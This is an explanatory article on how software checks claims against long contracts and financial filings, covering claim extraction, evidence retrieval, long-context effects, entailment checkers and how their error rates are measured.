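# How far software can check claims against long legal and financial documents

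## What a claim-to-source check is and what it can miss

A claim-to-source check tests whether a document supports a statement about it. The statement might be that a supply contract caps the supplier's liability at $5 million, or that a company's revenue rose 6% in a year. To check it, a person or a program finds the relevant part of the contract or accounts and compares the two. Lawyers and auditors have long done this by hand. Lawyers look up every authority cited in a brief before it goes to court, and auditors trace the figures in an annual report back to the ledgers. Software now does part of this work, mainly because large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have created more of it. They draft memos, summaries and briefs faster than anyone can check them, and some of what they write has no basis in the sources.

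A *claim* is a single statement about what a document says, small enough to be either true or false. The *source* is the document or set of documents that the claim is checked against. A *checker* is any program that decides whether the source supports the claim.

The source *supports* a claim if a careful reader who accepted everything in the source would have to accept the claim too, and *contradicts* it if that reader would have to reject it. If the source leaves the matter open, the claim is *not mentioned*. Claims that are contradicted or not mentioned are *unsupported*. This three-way scheme comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program judges whether one text follows from another. Koreeda and Manning (2021) applied it to whole contracts in *ContractNLI*. They paired each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement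 may survive termination", labelled each pair with one of the three relations, and marked any sentences that decided the label.

### One clause, one table, ten claims

Suppose a supply contract contains this clause:

> 8.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed $5,000,000 in any Contract Year, except for liability arising from a breach of Section 11 (Confidentiality).

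And suppose the Supplier's annual report contains this table:

| Revenue, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 300 | 330 |
| Services | 100 | 94 |
| Total | 400 | 424 |

Here are five kinds of claim that a writer might make about each.

| Kind of claim | About the clause | About the table | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The Supplier's liability has a cap of $5 million a Contract Year, except for confidentiality breaches | Total revenue rose 6% | Supported |
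| Wrong value | The cap is $50 million a Contract Year | Services revenue rose 6% | Contradicted |
| Dropped condition | The Supplier's liability can never exceed $5 million in a Contract Year | Revenue rose 10% | Contradicted |
| Fabricated | The Buyer's liability has a cap of $2 million | Sales in Europe came to $120 million | Not mentioned |
| Never mentioned | The Supplier carries liability insurance | New customers account for the growth | Not mentioned |

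Wrong values are the easiest errors to catch. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026), an audit of how language models extract terms from 510 commercial contracts, gives the example of a claim that the cap on liability is $5,000,000. The claim contains one number, so comparing it directly with the source is enough to check it. A duty with exceptions is harder to check because the claim must preserve the modal verb, the exception, the scope and the dates.

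Nearly every word of the claim that drops the condition has a counterpart in the clause, but the claim omits the exception that follows "except" at the end. Lawyers call an exception that removes certain cases from a contract rule a *carve-out*. This one leaves confidentiality breaches without a cap, so "can never exceed" is wrong. A milder wording, "Section 8.2 caps the Supplier's liability at $5 million", is harder to classify. It is accurate but incomplete, and it would badly mislead a client whose secrets the Supplier had leaked.

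Three labels leave no room for a claim that is only partly supported. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked 77,272 claims from AI-written memos against company filings and added a fourth label, "partially verified". They used it when the central statement held but the evidence left some value, qualifier or comparison open. Between 27% and 42% of claims received this label, depending on which AI system wrote the memo. Counting all of these claims as errors would give a much higher error rate for the same memos than counting none of them.

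The fabricated claims get the same verdict as the claims that may be true but that the clause never mentions. Nobody agreed a cap on the Buyer's liability, but a model might produce one because contracts often have one. The Supplier may well carry insurance, and the writer may have learned so from a broker's certificate. A checker given only the clause and the claim can't tell these two cases apart, so the user has to find out which it is. This matters because, as Yadav and Gurugubelli point out, people may rely for months on a liability cap that a model invented.

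### Faithful to the source, true of the world

All of these verdicts concern *faithfulness*, which is whether a claim matches its source, not whether it is true. Suppose the company booked $40 million of 2025 sales that never took place, and its revenue actually fell. The claim "total revenue rose 6%" would still match the table, so even a perfect checker would pass it. Unless the false figures happened to disagree with others in the same report, catching the error would require a different source, such as bank statements or the customers' own records.

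Luo and colleagues therefore label claims only by whether they match the disclosures the team selected. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that do financial work, gives each claim separate verdicts on whether the agent's own working record supports it and whether the facts support it. A claim can pass either test and fail the other.

A claim can also be true without being faithful to its source. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos for Luo and colleagues found statements about events after the reporting period presented as established fact. Some of these statements may be correct, but the filings neither support nor contradict them, so a claim-to-source check tends to label them unverified, even where a memo's whole outlook depends on them.

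With contracts the gap is narrower, because the signed words largely create the obligation, but it does not close. If the parties sign an amendment a year later that raises the cap to $8 million, a claim that the cap is $5 million still matches the original agreement but is wrong about the Supplier's liability today. Someone has to decide which documents make up the source before the check begins, and the checker cannot correct a wrong choice.

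A claim-by-claim check also doesn't catch what a writer leaves out. "Product revenue rose 10%" is faithful to the table above, so a checker would accept it even if the analyst omitted the fall in services.

### Contracts, briefs and annual reports

Nobody can apply clause 8.2 on its own. The definitions section defines "Contract Year", "Agreement" may or may not include the exhibits at the back, and the width of the carve-out depends on Section 11. Koreeda and Manning ran into this problem when they marked evidence. For one claim, they had to include the contract's opening paragraph to show whom the clause was about. Most claims needed one or two passages, but some needed as many as nine.

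Their agreements averaged about 2,250 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), which is short for a contract, and the longest ran to 11,500. Even so, 86% of them exceeded the 512-token limit of BERT, the language model they built on. That limit matters less now because current models accept far longer texts, but software still has to find the relevant passages. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) reports that the 7,191 verdicts in the training part of the same collection involve 559,215 decisions about whether a given passage is evidence, or about 78 per verdict.

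Most of the evidence for a court brief is in other documents, such as earlier decisions, statutes, exhibits and transcripts. A checker has to obtain the cited document before it can compare the claim with it, and sometimes that document does not exist. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content as of November 2026.

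US public companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, and quarterly reports, called 10-Qs, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Machine-readable tags, in a system called XBRL, attach a concept, a period and a unit to each figure in these filings. The filings also contain a great deal of prose, and one claim about revenue may depend on a sentence of management commentary, a row in the income statement and a note on how the company counts a sale. The checker that Luo and colleagues built therefore confirms the company, the reporting period, the definition of the measure, the accounting basis and the units, among other things, before it compares any numbers. For example, a claim that revenue "rose 6%" can be right for the year and wrong for the last quarter, so figures for different periods do not contradict each other.

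A document's length matters most when checking a claim that something is absent from it. A single passage can show that a document covers a subject, but a checker has to go through the whole document to establish that it doesn't. Luo and colleagues found three sections of a memo on Home Depot's results stating that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave the figure as 0.8%. Codex, the OpenAI agent that wrote the memo, made 132 false statements of this kind, about a third of all its claims that contradicted the filings. A "supported" verdict has a similar weakness, because an exception forty pages later can override a clause that looks conclusive on its own.

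### The stages of a check

A full check starts by splitting the text into claims and searching the source for passages that bear on each one. Either an *entailment checker*, a model that estimates whether the passage implies the claim, or an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to give a verdict, then judges the claim against the passage. If the claim cites an authority, the system also tests whether the cited document exists and supports the statement. It extracts terms and figures into fixed fields (party, amount, period, unit) to compare them exactly, and recomputes totals and growth rates from them. Finally, it returns a verdict or abstains. Few systems run every stage on every claim. Luo and colleagues match reported values against a store of official figures, recalculate computed changes, and search the text for explanations. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes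 a design that compares exact claims mechanically with the stored value and sends interpretive ones to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage. A claim fails if the system cannot retrieve its source.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can pass an unsupported claim, which is a *false accept*, or reject a supported one, which is a *false alarm*. False accepts leave errors in the finished document, while false alarms take up an expert's time and, as Hobbs and Hinson note, lead people to ignore the checker.

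Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the GauntletScore checker, published results for 558 claims drawn from summaries of news articles, each with a human label. From their percentages one can rebuild the counts for one of the commercial models they tested by itself:

| | Supported claims (501) | Unsupported claims (57) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passes the claim | 488 correct | 36 false accepts |
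| Checker rejects the claim | 13 false alarms | 21 correct |

The model got 509 of the 558 right, or 91%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a program which passed everything would get 90%, because so few of the claims were unsupported. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for the lopsided mix. It is the average of the share of supported claims kept and the share of unsupported claims caught:

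$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{488}{501}+\frac{21}{57}\right)\approx 67.1\%$$

A program that passed everything would score 50%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines this model with two others, also got exactly 509 claims right. But it made 25 false alarms and 24 false accepts, and its balanced accuracy is 76.5%. (With only 57 unsupported claims to go on, the 95% interval is wide, from about 70% to 83%.)

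Balanced accuracy can also hide differences in the kinds of errors systems make. On a larger sample of 2,992 claims from several kinds of text, the combined system kept 82.5% of supported claims and caught 77.5% of unsupported ones, while one of its component models alone kept 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies differ by less than half a point, but a firm most worried about false accepts would choose the single model, so it helps to have both rates. For contract terms, Yadav and Gurugubelli report separately the share of absent clauses that a model reports as present and the share of present clauses that it misses.

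*Abstention* is a checker's refusal to give a verdict when it cannot establish one. It differs from "not mentioned", which is a finding about the source. A checker should abstain if the scan of an exhibit is illegible, but should answer "not mentioned" if a complete and legible contract has no insurance clause. Published scores treat unresolved claims inconsistently. Hobbs and Hinson scored the 7 claims their system refused in its full test as rejections. Luo and colleagues label 5% to 11% of claims "unverified", meaning that they are checkable but the available evidence cannot resolve them, and do not count these as errors. A checker that abstained on every difficult claim could have a very low error rate, so the rate means little without the share of claims it answered.

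### How often language models depart from a source

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting unsupported AI output, keeps a running measure of how often models produce it. It asks each model to summarise each of more than 7,700 articles, some of them on law and finance, using only the information in that article. It then publishes a "hallucination rate", the percentage of summaries with unsupported content. In the table of 22 October 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson report it, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for its older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

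The models are given the article and only have to stick to it, so the rates are worrying for anyone summarising a 10-K, particularly since Vectara finds that they rise with the article's length and complexity. But the rates are for whole summaries and don't directly measure the error rate per claim, which can be far lower. In the memos that Luo and colleagues studied, fewer than 2% of claims contradicted the filings, but about four in ten memos contained at least one such claim.

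The rates also come from an automated checker. Vectara's own model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on Vectara's measurement work, gives the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for building a second judge, FaithJudge, which draws on human-annotated examples.

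How much the checker's mistakes matter depends on how rare real errors are. If a share *r* of a model's summaries is truly unfaithful, and the checker catches a share *c* of those and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the rest, the published rate is

$$rc+(1-r)f$$

If *c* is 80% and *f* is 5%, values chosen only for illustration, a model that makes errors in 10% of its summaries would have a measured error rate of 12.5%. A model that makes errors in 3% would have a measured rate of 7.3%, and about two-thirds of its flagged summaries would be false alarms.

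## Splitting a text into claims and finding the evidence

One sentence in a memo may contain two figures, a condition and an opinion, and the next may begin with an "it" that makes sense only after reading the first. Mistakes in splitting such prose into claims, or in finding the evidence for each claim, are easy to miss because the checker still returns a verdict, even if it has checked the wrong claim or used the wrong passage.

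### From a memo to a list of claims

The usual method goes back to FActScore, a 2023 measure of the accuracy of AI-written biographies. It used a language model to break each biography into short facts, then calculated the share that a reference source supported. It did not work well on other kinds of text. *VERISCORE* (2024), which proposes a replacement, gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, from which FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game." Nobody can check that claim without knowing who "his" refers to. FActScore also extracted every claim, including those nobody could verify. A successor called SAFE added one step to rewrite vague references and another to discard irrelevant claims, but the second step also discarded some verifiable ones.

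Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a more careful method from Microsoft Research called Claimify. To see how it works, take a memo about the supply contract whose clause 8.2 limits the Supplier's liability to $5 million per Contract Year, except for confidentiality breaches. Under the heading "Supplier's exposure", the memo reads:

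> The Supplier signed with the Buyer in March. It can never be liable for more than $5 million in a Contract Year unless it breaches confidentiality, which seems a fair bargain.

1. **Sentence splitting.** An ordinary program cuts the text at the ends of sentences. It keeps some neighbouring sentences, and optionally the headings, as context for each one.
2. **Selection.** A language model removes whatever nobody could verify, in this case "which seems a fair bargain".
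3. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words or structures with more than one reading and decides whether a group of readers would probably agree on one of them. "It" could be the Supplier or the Buyer, but the heading settles the matter. If the context doesn't settle it, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, including any parts that were clear.
4. **Decomposition.** The model writes claims that stand alone, with inferred words in square brackets: "The Supplier can never be liable [under the Agreement] for more than $5 million in a Contract Year unless it breaches confidentiality."

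Figures also need their missing context added in brackets. "Revenue rose 6%" becomes "[The Supplier's total] revenue rose 6% [from 2024 to 2025]". The brackets help a reviewer because they mark what the model inferred, which is less reliable than the writer's own words.

It is hard to tell how much context a claim needs just by reading it. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the missing context added, and searched the web for evidence each time. Even with Claimify, the added context changed the verdict on about 12% of claims. For another 7% to 8%, both versions were judged to be supported, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. Their example is "Miller has been described as an architect", from a sentence about Stephen Miller and US immigration policy. A search could return a page about a John Miller who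 designs buildings, which would seem to support the claim. Shared names are less common in a contract than on the web, but the same kind of mistake is easy to make in an annual report, where each measure recurs for several years, quarters and divisions.

### How a split can lose the condition

Extraction prompts tend to push towards short claims. One that *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reproduces tells the model to "Split compound sentences into atomic claims" and to add no new ones, but gives no instruction about exceptions. A model that followed it literally could cut the memo's sentence at "unless" and produce this claim:

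> The Supplier can never be liable for more than $5 million in a Contract Year.

Clause 8.2 contradicts that, so the checker would be right to reject it, but the writer would get a false alarm about a correct sentence. The memo's sentence has the form "if there is no confidentiality breach, the limit holds", which does not imply that the limit holds.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide an error. Suppose the memo had the rule backwards and said, "The $5 million limit applies only if the Supplier breaches confidentiality." A model might extract "A $5 million limit applies to the Supplier's liability" and "Whether the limit applies depends on whether the Supplier breaches confidentiality". The clause supports the second claim and, on a lenient reading, the first, so both could pass even though the memo's sentence is wrong.

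One safeguard is to test whether each extracted claim follows from its source sentence. Another is to list the details in that sentence and check whether the claims cover them. Metropolitansky and Larson ran both tests on four extraction methods, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

| Method | Claims tested for whether they follow | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered |
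|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from what the chatbot had written. VeriScore's claims nearly always did, but it left out 44% of the verifiable details. Even Claimify missed about one in eight of them. Details that aren't extracted are never checked, and a user who sees that every listed claim passed can't tell that any are missing without going back to the original text.

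The percentages depend on GPT-4o, which both extracted the claims and judged them. When Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o's entailment judgments on five. That makes the gap between 96.6% and 99.0% look less secure, but it is hardly enough to explain DnD's result. An older entailment model did much worse, with 12 or 32 disagreements depending on how they set it up.

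There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a text into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could go on to extract "California exists". They cite earlier work in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking, and they leave the fineness of splitting out of their measures of quality. For contracts, it would be sensible to stop before separating a rule from its condition.

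Lists cause a related problem. In most of their tests, Metropolitansky and Larson gave the model only the five sentences before the one it was processing, and they warn that in a long list this may leave out the introductory line. If a memo's list begins "The Supplier need not:" and the seventh item is "notify the Buyer of price changes", an extractor without the introductory line could easily turn that item into a duty to notify.

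### Searching for the right passage

Once the claims are ready, the system can either give a model the entire source or search it for relevant passages. To search, it cuts the source into *chunks*, often of a few hundred tokens, and ranks them by how well they match the claim.

Word matching, usually with a formula called BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. It works well for names, section numbers and fixed terms, but a search for "cap on damages" may miss a clause worded "total liability shall not exceed". Embedding search can find such a clause because it uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. But it can confuse "net income" with "net loss", because the two terms appear in almost identical sentences. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a set of tests on company filings, includes a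 hybrid search that gives the two kinds of score equal weight. Many systems then add a *reranker*, a slower model that processes the claim together with each of the best candidates and reorders them.

Filings are hard to search because much of their wording repeats. The sentence reporting this year's revenue looks much like last year's and like a competitor's. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes how reranking by meaning favours passages that are on topic but aren't valid evidence for the question. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *FinRank*. They wrote 1,185 questions about the 10-K and 10-Q filings of 22 companies and marked the passages that answer each one. They also picked out by hand similar passages that don't answer it, taken from elsewhere in the filing, other periods and comparable companies.

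In one test, a system has to pick the right passage over a wrong one. Accuracy fell by 13.0 to 20.5 percentage points when the wrong passages were similar to the right ones instead of random. A system that can tell a revenue table from a paragraph about office leases may therefore be much worse at telling the 2025 revenue table from the 2024 one. If a checker is given the wrong year's table, it can reject a correct growth rate or accept a figure that the writer copied from the wrong year.

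Searching the whole collection was harder still. The best embedding model that Mansouri and colleagues report, with 7 billion parameters, had a Recall@10 of 44.8%, so its first ten results contained less than half of the relevant evidence. Embedding models with under a billion parameters beat plain word matching by at most 3.5 points, and one adapted to finance did 9.7 points worse than word matching. These models are fairly small, and a current AI agent that searches, reads and searches again might do better. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that embeddings or financial training will fix the problem.

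The kind of training may matter more. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) trains an embedding model on 26,879 pairs of a question and a confusingly similar wrong passage. Of these passages, 38.2% are about another period, 29.5% about another measure and 21.1% about another entity, such as a subsidiary instead of its parent. Most of the rest have the wrong level of detail, such as one division's figure in place of the company's. The training minimises

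$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s(q,p_i)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the question *q* and a passage, *p*⁺ is the right passage, the sum runs over the right passage and the wrong ones, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss gets close to zero only if the right passage scores well above all the others. If the wrong passages are random, the model can achieve that by learning to recognise topics, so training does little to make it sensitive to the year.

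Software also has to find the right page within a document. On 150 questions about company filings, *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering* found that reranking and some other refinements helped systems pick the right document, but all of them still fell well short of what was possible in finding the right page.

### A definition on page 3 and a rule on page 90

Some claims need two passages that look nothing alike. Suppose clause 8.2 is on page 90 of the supply contract, and page 3 has this definition:

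> "Contract Year" means each period of twelve months beginning on 1 July.

A memo claims that, confidentiality aside, the Supplier cannot be liable for more than $5 million in calendar 2025. A search easily finds clause 8.2 on page 90, because the clause and the claim both mention the Supplier, the liability, the amount and the exception. The definition of Contract Year shares almost nothing with the claim and will probably rank below dozens of other chunks that mention the Supplier. A checker given only page 90 would probably pass the claim. But calendar 2025 covers the second half of one Contract Year and the first half of the next, each with its own $5 million limit, so the Supplier could be liable for up to $10 million that year.

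A second search for the capitalised terms in the first passage would help here, but each extra passage a claim requires is another one the system could miss. If a system finds each required passage 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds both of two passages 81% of the time. The hardest claims that Koreeda and Manning labelled needed nine passages, and the system would find all nine 39% of the time.

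### Giving the model the whole document

A model given the whole contract has both pages and only has to use them. How reliably it does so may depend on the length of the text.

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) uses financial filings to test how the length of a text and the position of the evidence affect a checker's score. According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the test starts with chunks of about 500 tokens from four types of filing. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote faithful and unfaithful answers to questions about each chunk, and human experts validated a subset. Ji and colleagues then surrounded each chunk with real filing text to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The question and answer stay the same, so any change in the score should come from the length or the position.

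Scores fell as the contexts grew and also depended on where the evidence appeared. Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a post on an accounting-software company's blog, gives some F1 scores for the original short chunks. F1 combines the share of a checker's flags that are right with the share of errors it catches. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.916, but it had also written the answers. Qwen3-30B scored 0.882 when it reasoned before answering and 0.848 when it didn't, while an older 7-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning (further training) on PHANTOM's own examples substantially improved a model of that size.

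Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the unfaithful ones average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No unfaithful answer has fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more, without checking the filing, would therefore catch all the unfaithful answers and wrongly flag at most half of the faithful ones. Its F1 score on those pairs would be at least 0.80. By comparison, 0.848 looks much less impressive, and fine-tuning on PHANTOM may partly teach a model to judge answers by their length.

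In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues found no effect of length. They generated new unfaithful answers to PHANTOM questions and ran an LLM judge on them, and it missed 19% to 24% whether the context was short or long. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt for an improved version of their judge includes the correct answer. If the first version's did too, the judge could compare the two answers without finding anything in the filing. (The first version's accuracy of 80.2% is also unimpressive, since flagging every answer would have scored about 89%.)

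Results from other tests are mostly consistent with PHANTOM's. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models typically checked claims less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, even when the context contained the evidence. The decline was uneven: two Qwen models were least accurate at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at longer lengths. In *LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether models can spot errors in summaries of novels, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.588 at 16,000 tokens to 0.517 at 100,000. Some models wrote a new summary of the novel instead of checking the one they were given. Fine-tuning for long texts helped on this test too.

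The surrounding text seems to matter as much as the position. In the main test at 32,000 tokens in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), moving the test item from the end of the text to the middle reduced the accuracy of all five models by between 14 and 90 percentage points. Kimi fell from 96% to 54%. With neutral filler around the item, the accuracy of four of the five models changed by no more than two points. The other pages of an annual report are full of similar figures, so they are not neutral filler.

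Accuracy also varies a good deal between models. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 could extract stated facts almost perfectly from anywhere in the text, while Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy at drawing inferences dropped to nearly 50% in the middle. Telling GPT-5 mini not to make things up made it fail systematically on facts in the middle and later parts once the text filled more than 60% of its capacity.

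*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026), an industry site's test, used 204 questions to check whether models would invent evidence for a measure that the document does not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%, while Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented any. These are good results for catching fabricated claims, but a model that answered "not there" too readily would also score well, and as a checker it would reject claims that the source supports.

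### Right answers with incomplete evidence

*FinDVer* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the whole task in finance. Experts annotated 2,400 examples of claims about long financial documents that mix text and tables. Some claims required finding a fact, while others required a calculation or financial knowledge. GPT-4o, the best system at the time, did worse than human experts. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) used 700 of the claims and found that the financial documents were about ten times as long, on average, as the texts in a general benchmark for summaries.

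*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 in more detail, though with questions instead of claims and with documents from many fields. It used 1,124 questions about 273 PDFs averaging 51 pages. For each question, a model had to name the pages with the evidence, mark the relevant regions, state the facts it found there and then answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.9% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 76.0% and GPT-5.4 62.7%.

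The evidence was much worse than the answers. Even the best model on this measure gave a complete chain of pages, regions and facts for only 29% of its correct answers. Marking the exact region of a page is a strict requirement, and a lawyer might need only the page number. But the models also misread what they found. Only 68.7% of the facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro took from the right pages were consistent with the human annotations. Questions were hardest when the evidence was spread across distant pages, as with the definition on page 3 and the rule on page 90.

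### Multiplying the errors

A rough estimate for the full check is the product of its stages:

$$P(\text{correct verdict}) \approx P(\text{claim well formed}) \times P(\text{evidence found}) \times P(\text{verdict right})$$

Suppose that 98% of claims are well formed, the search finds all the evidence for 85% of those, and the judge is right 90% of the time when it has the right claim and the right evidence. All three steps then succeed for 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 75%, of claims. A vendor could truthfully advertise a judge with 90% accuracy even though about one claim in four goes wrong. Halving the search's misses would raise the total to 82%, compared with 79% from halving the judge's errors.

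The second and third rates must be measured on claims that passed the earlier stages. If the rates come from separate tests, multiplying them assumes that the stages fail independently. They probably don't, because a claim with a distant exception is hard to split, search for and judge. If the separately measured failure rates were 2%, 15% and 10%, the share of claims that passed all three stages could range from 73%, if no claim failed more than one stage, to 85%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

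Multiplying the stages' success rates also assumes that a failure at any stage spoils the verdict, which is roughly true of supported claims. If the search misses the only passage that supports a claim, the checker will probably report "not mentioned", which is a false alarm. A fabricated claim has no supporting passage to find, so a poor search does little harm and may even make the checker look good. A poor search is most dangerous when a claim omits a condition, because if it finds the rule but misses the exception, the checker accepts a false claim.

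Feng and colleagues' results show that a model can answer more questions correctly than the evidence it gathers would support. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.6% for finding the right pages (an F1 score) and 68.7% for the facts it took from them. Multiplying the two gives about 60%, yet it answered 78.9% of the questions correctly. This comparison is rough, because neither score is a probability per question and not every question needs every fact. Still, some answers were right even though the model had missed or misread part of the evidence, and a reviewer could not have confirmed those answers by following its citations.

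## Entailment checkers and their error rates

Once the search has found a passage, an entailment checker estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim. The user sets a threshold, usually 0.5, and the checker passes every claim that scores above it.

Suppose three claims about the supply contract score 0.96, 0.62 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 passes the first two, and a threshold of 0.8 passes only the first. A higher threshold passes fewer unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones, so the best setting depends on which mistake does more harm. The scores are not always good probabilities, so the share of supported claims among those that score 0.62 may not be close to 62%. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) reports that most checkers return scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold make little difference.

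### Comparing sentence by sentence

Early entailment models learned from pairs of single sentences, and they did badly when researchers gave them a whole article and a whole summary. In one test, such a model got 52% of verdicts right, little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, got much better results by comparing every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. Their example has an article of four sentences and a summary of three. Each cell gives the model's probability that the article sentence implies the summary sentence:

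| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The method takes the best score in each column and averages them. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the score for article sentence *i* and summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, then

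$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}=\frac{0.98+0.99+0.04}{3}=0.67$$

The score of 0.04 is correct because nothing in the article supports the third summary sentence. When given the whole article and summary at once, the same model missed the error and returned 0.91.

Averaging sentence scores can hide a single bad sentence in a longer text. If 19 sentences in a memo score 0.98 and one fabricated sentence scores 0.04, the average is 0.93. A claim-by-claim check avoids this by applying the threshold to each claim's best score.

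Taking the best score can also fail when a claim depends on more than one passage. Suppose a memo about the supply contract claims that, confidentiality breaches aside, the Supplier's liability for the twelve months from 1 July 2025 cannot exceed $5 million. This follows from clause 8.2 combined with the definition of Contract Year (twelve months from 1 July), but not from either alone. If clause 8.2 scored 0.40 and the definition 0.03 (both figures are invented), the checker would take 0.40 and reject a correct claim.

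A checker that scores a claim against each passage and keeps the highest score can pass a false claim. Suppose clause 8.2 of a contract caps the Supplier's liability at $5 million in a Contract Year, but Section 11 contains an exception for confidentiality. The claim that the Supplier can never be liable for more than $5 million in a Contract Year might score 0.97 against clause 8.2 and 0.01 against Section 11. The checker would keep the 0.97 and pass the claim.

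Laban and colleagues also built a version that learns from all the scores in a column. It raised balanced accuracy on their six sets of news summaries from 72.1% to 74.4%. But it uses only the support scores, so a passage contradicting the claim can score as low as an unrelated one. Adding the model's contradiction scores didn't help (74.0%).

Larger passages help when the two pieces of evidence are close together, but not when they are far apart. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and again on 500-token chunks. They looked at claims for which no single chunk contained all the wording that the claim shared with the document. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Fewer than 5% changed the other way.

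### From FactCC to MiniCheck

FactCC, from 2020, was one of the first checkers built for this task. Its developers altered correct summary sentences by rule, for example by negating them, and trained a classifier to tell the altered sentences from the originals. In Laban and colleagues' comparison, it had a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on its own test set but only 57.6% and 59.4% on two others. It had apparently learned to recognise the rule-based alterations better than the errors summarisers actually make.

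AlignScore, from 2023, was trained on about 4.7 million examples. The best MiniCheck model used only 35,000, but Tang and colleagues designed 14,000 of these to require more than word matching. For some of them, GPT-4 took each fact in a claim and wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. It then wrote a document containing both sentences. Leaving one out produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim.

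On Tang and colleagues' test, the simpler SummaC method had a balanced accuracy of 67.9%, AlignScore 70.4%, MiniCheck 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%. Checking all of the roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. However, MiniCheck's synthetic training documents averaged fewer than 200 words, and Tang and colleagues note that none of their test sets requires a checker to combine widely separated evidence. Learning to combine two sentences in a short text may not help a checker much when it has to combine a definition on page 3 with a rule on page 90.

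### Decision models and LLM judges

In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which answer a question by choosing from a fixed list of options. They return a probability for each option but no text. These models include Jev from TypeSafe, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity, d1-ultra from Liquid AI and Nimble from Bespoke Labs. Unlike MiniCheck, which can only judge whether a text supports a claim, decision models can also answer other kinds of question. To use one as a checker, a programmer supplies the passage, the claim and the options "supported" and "not supported".

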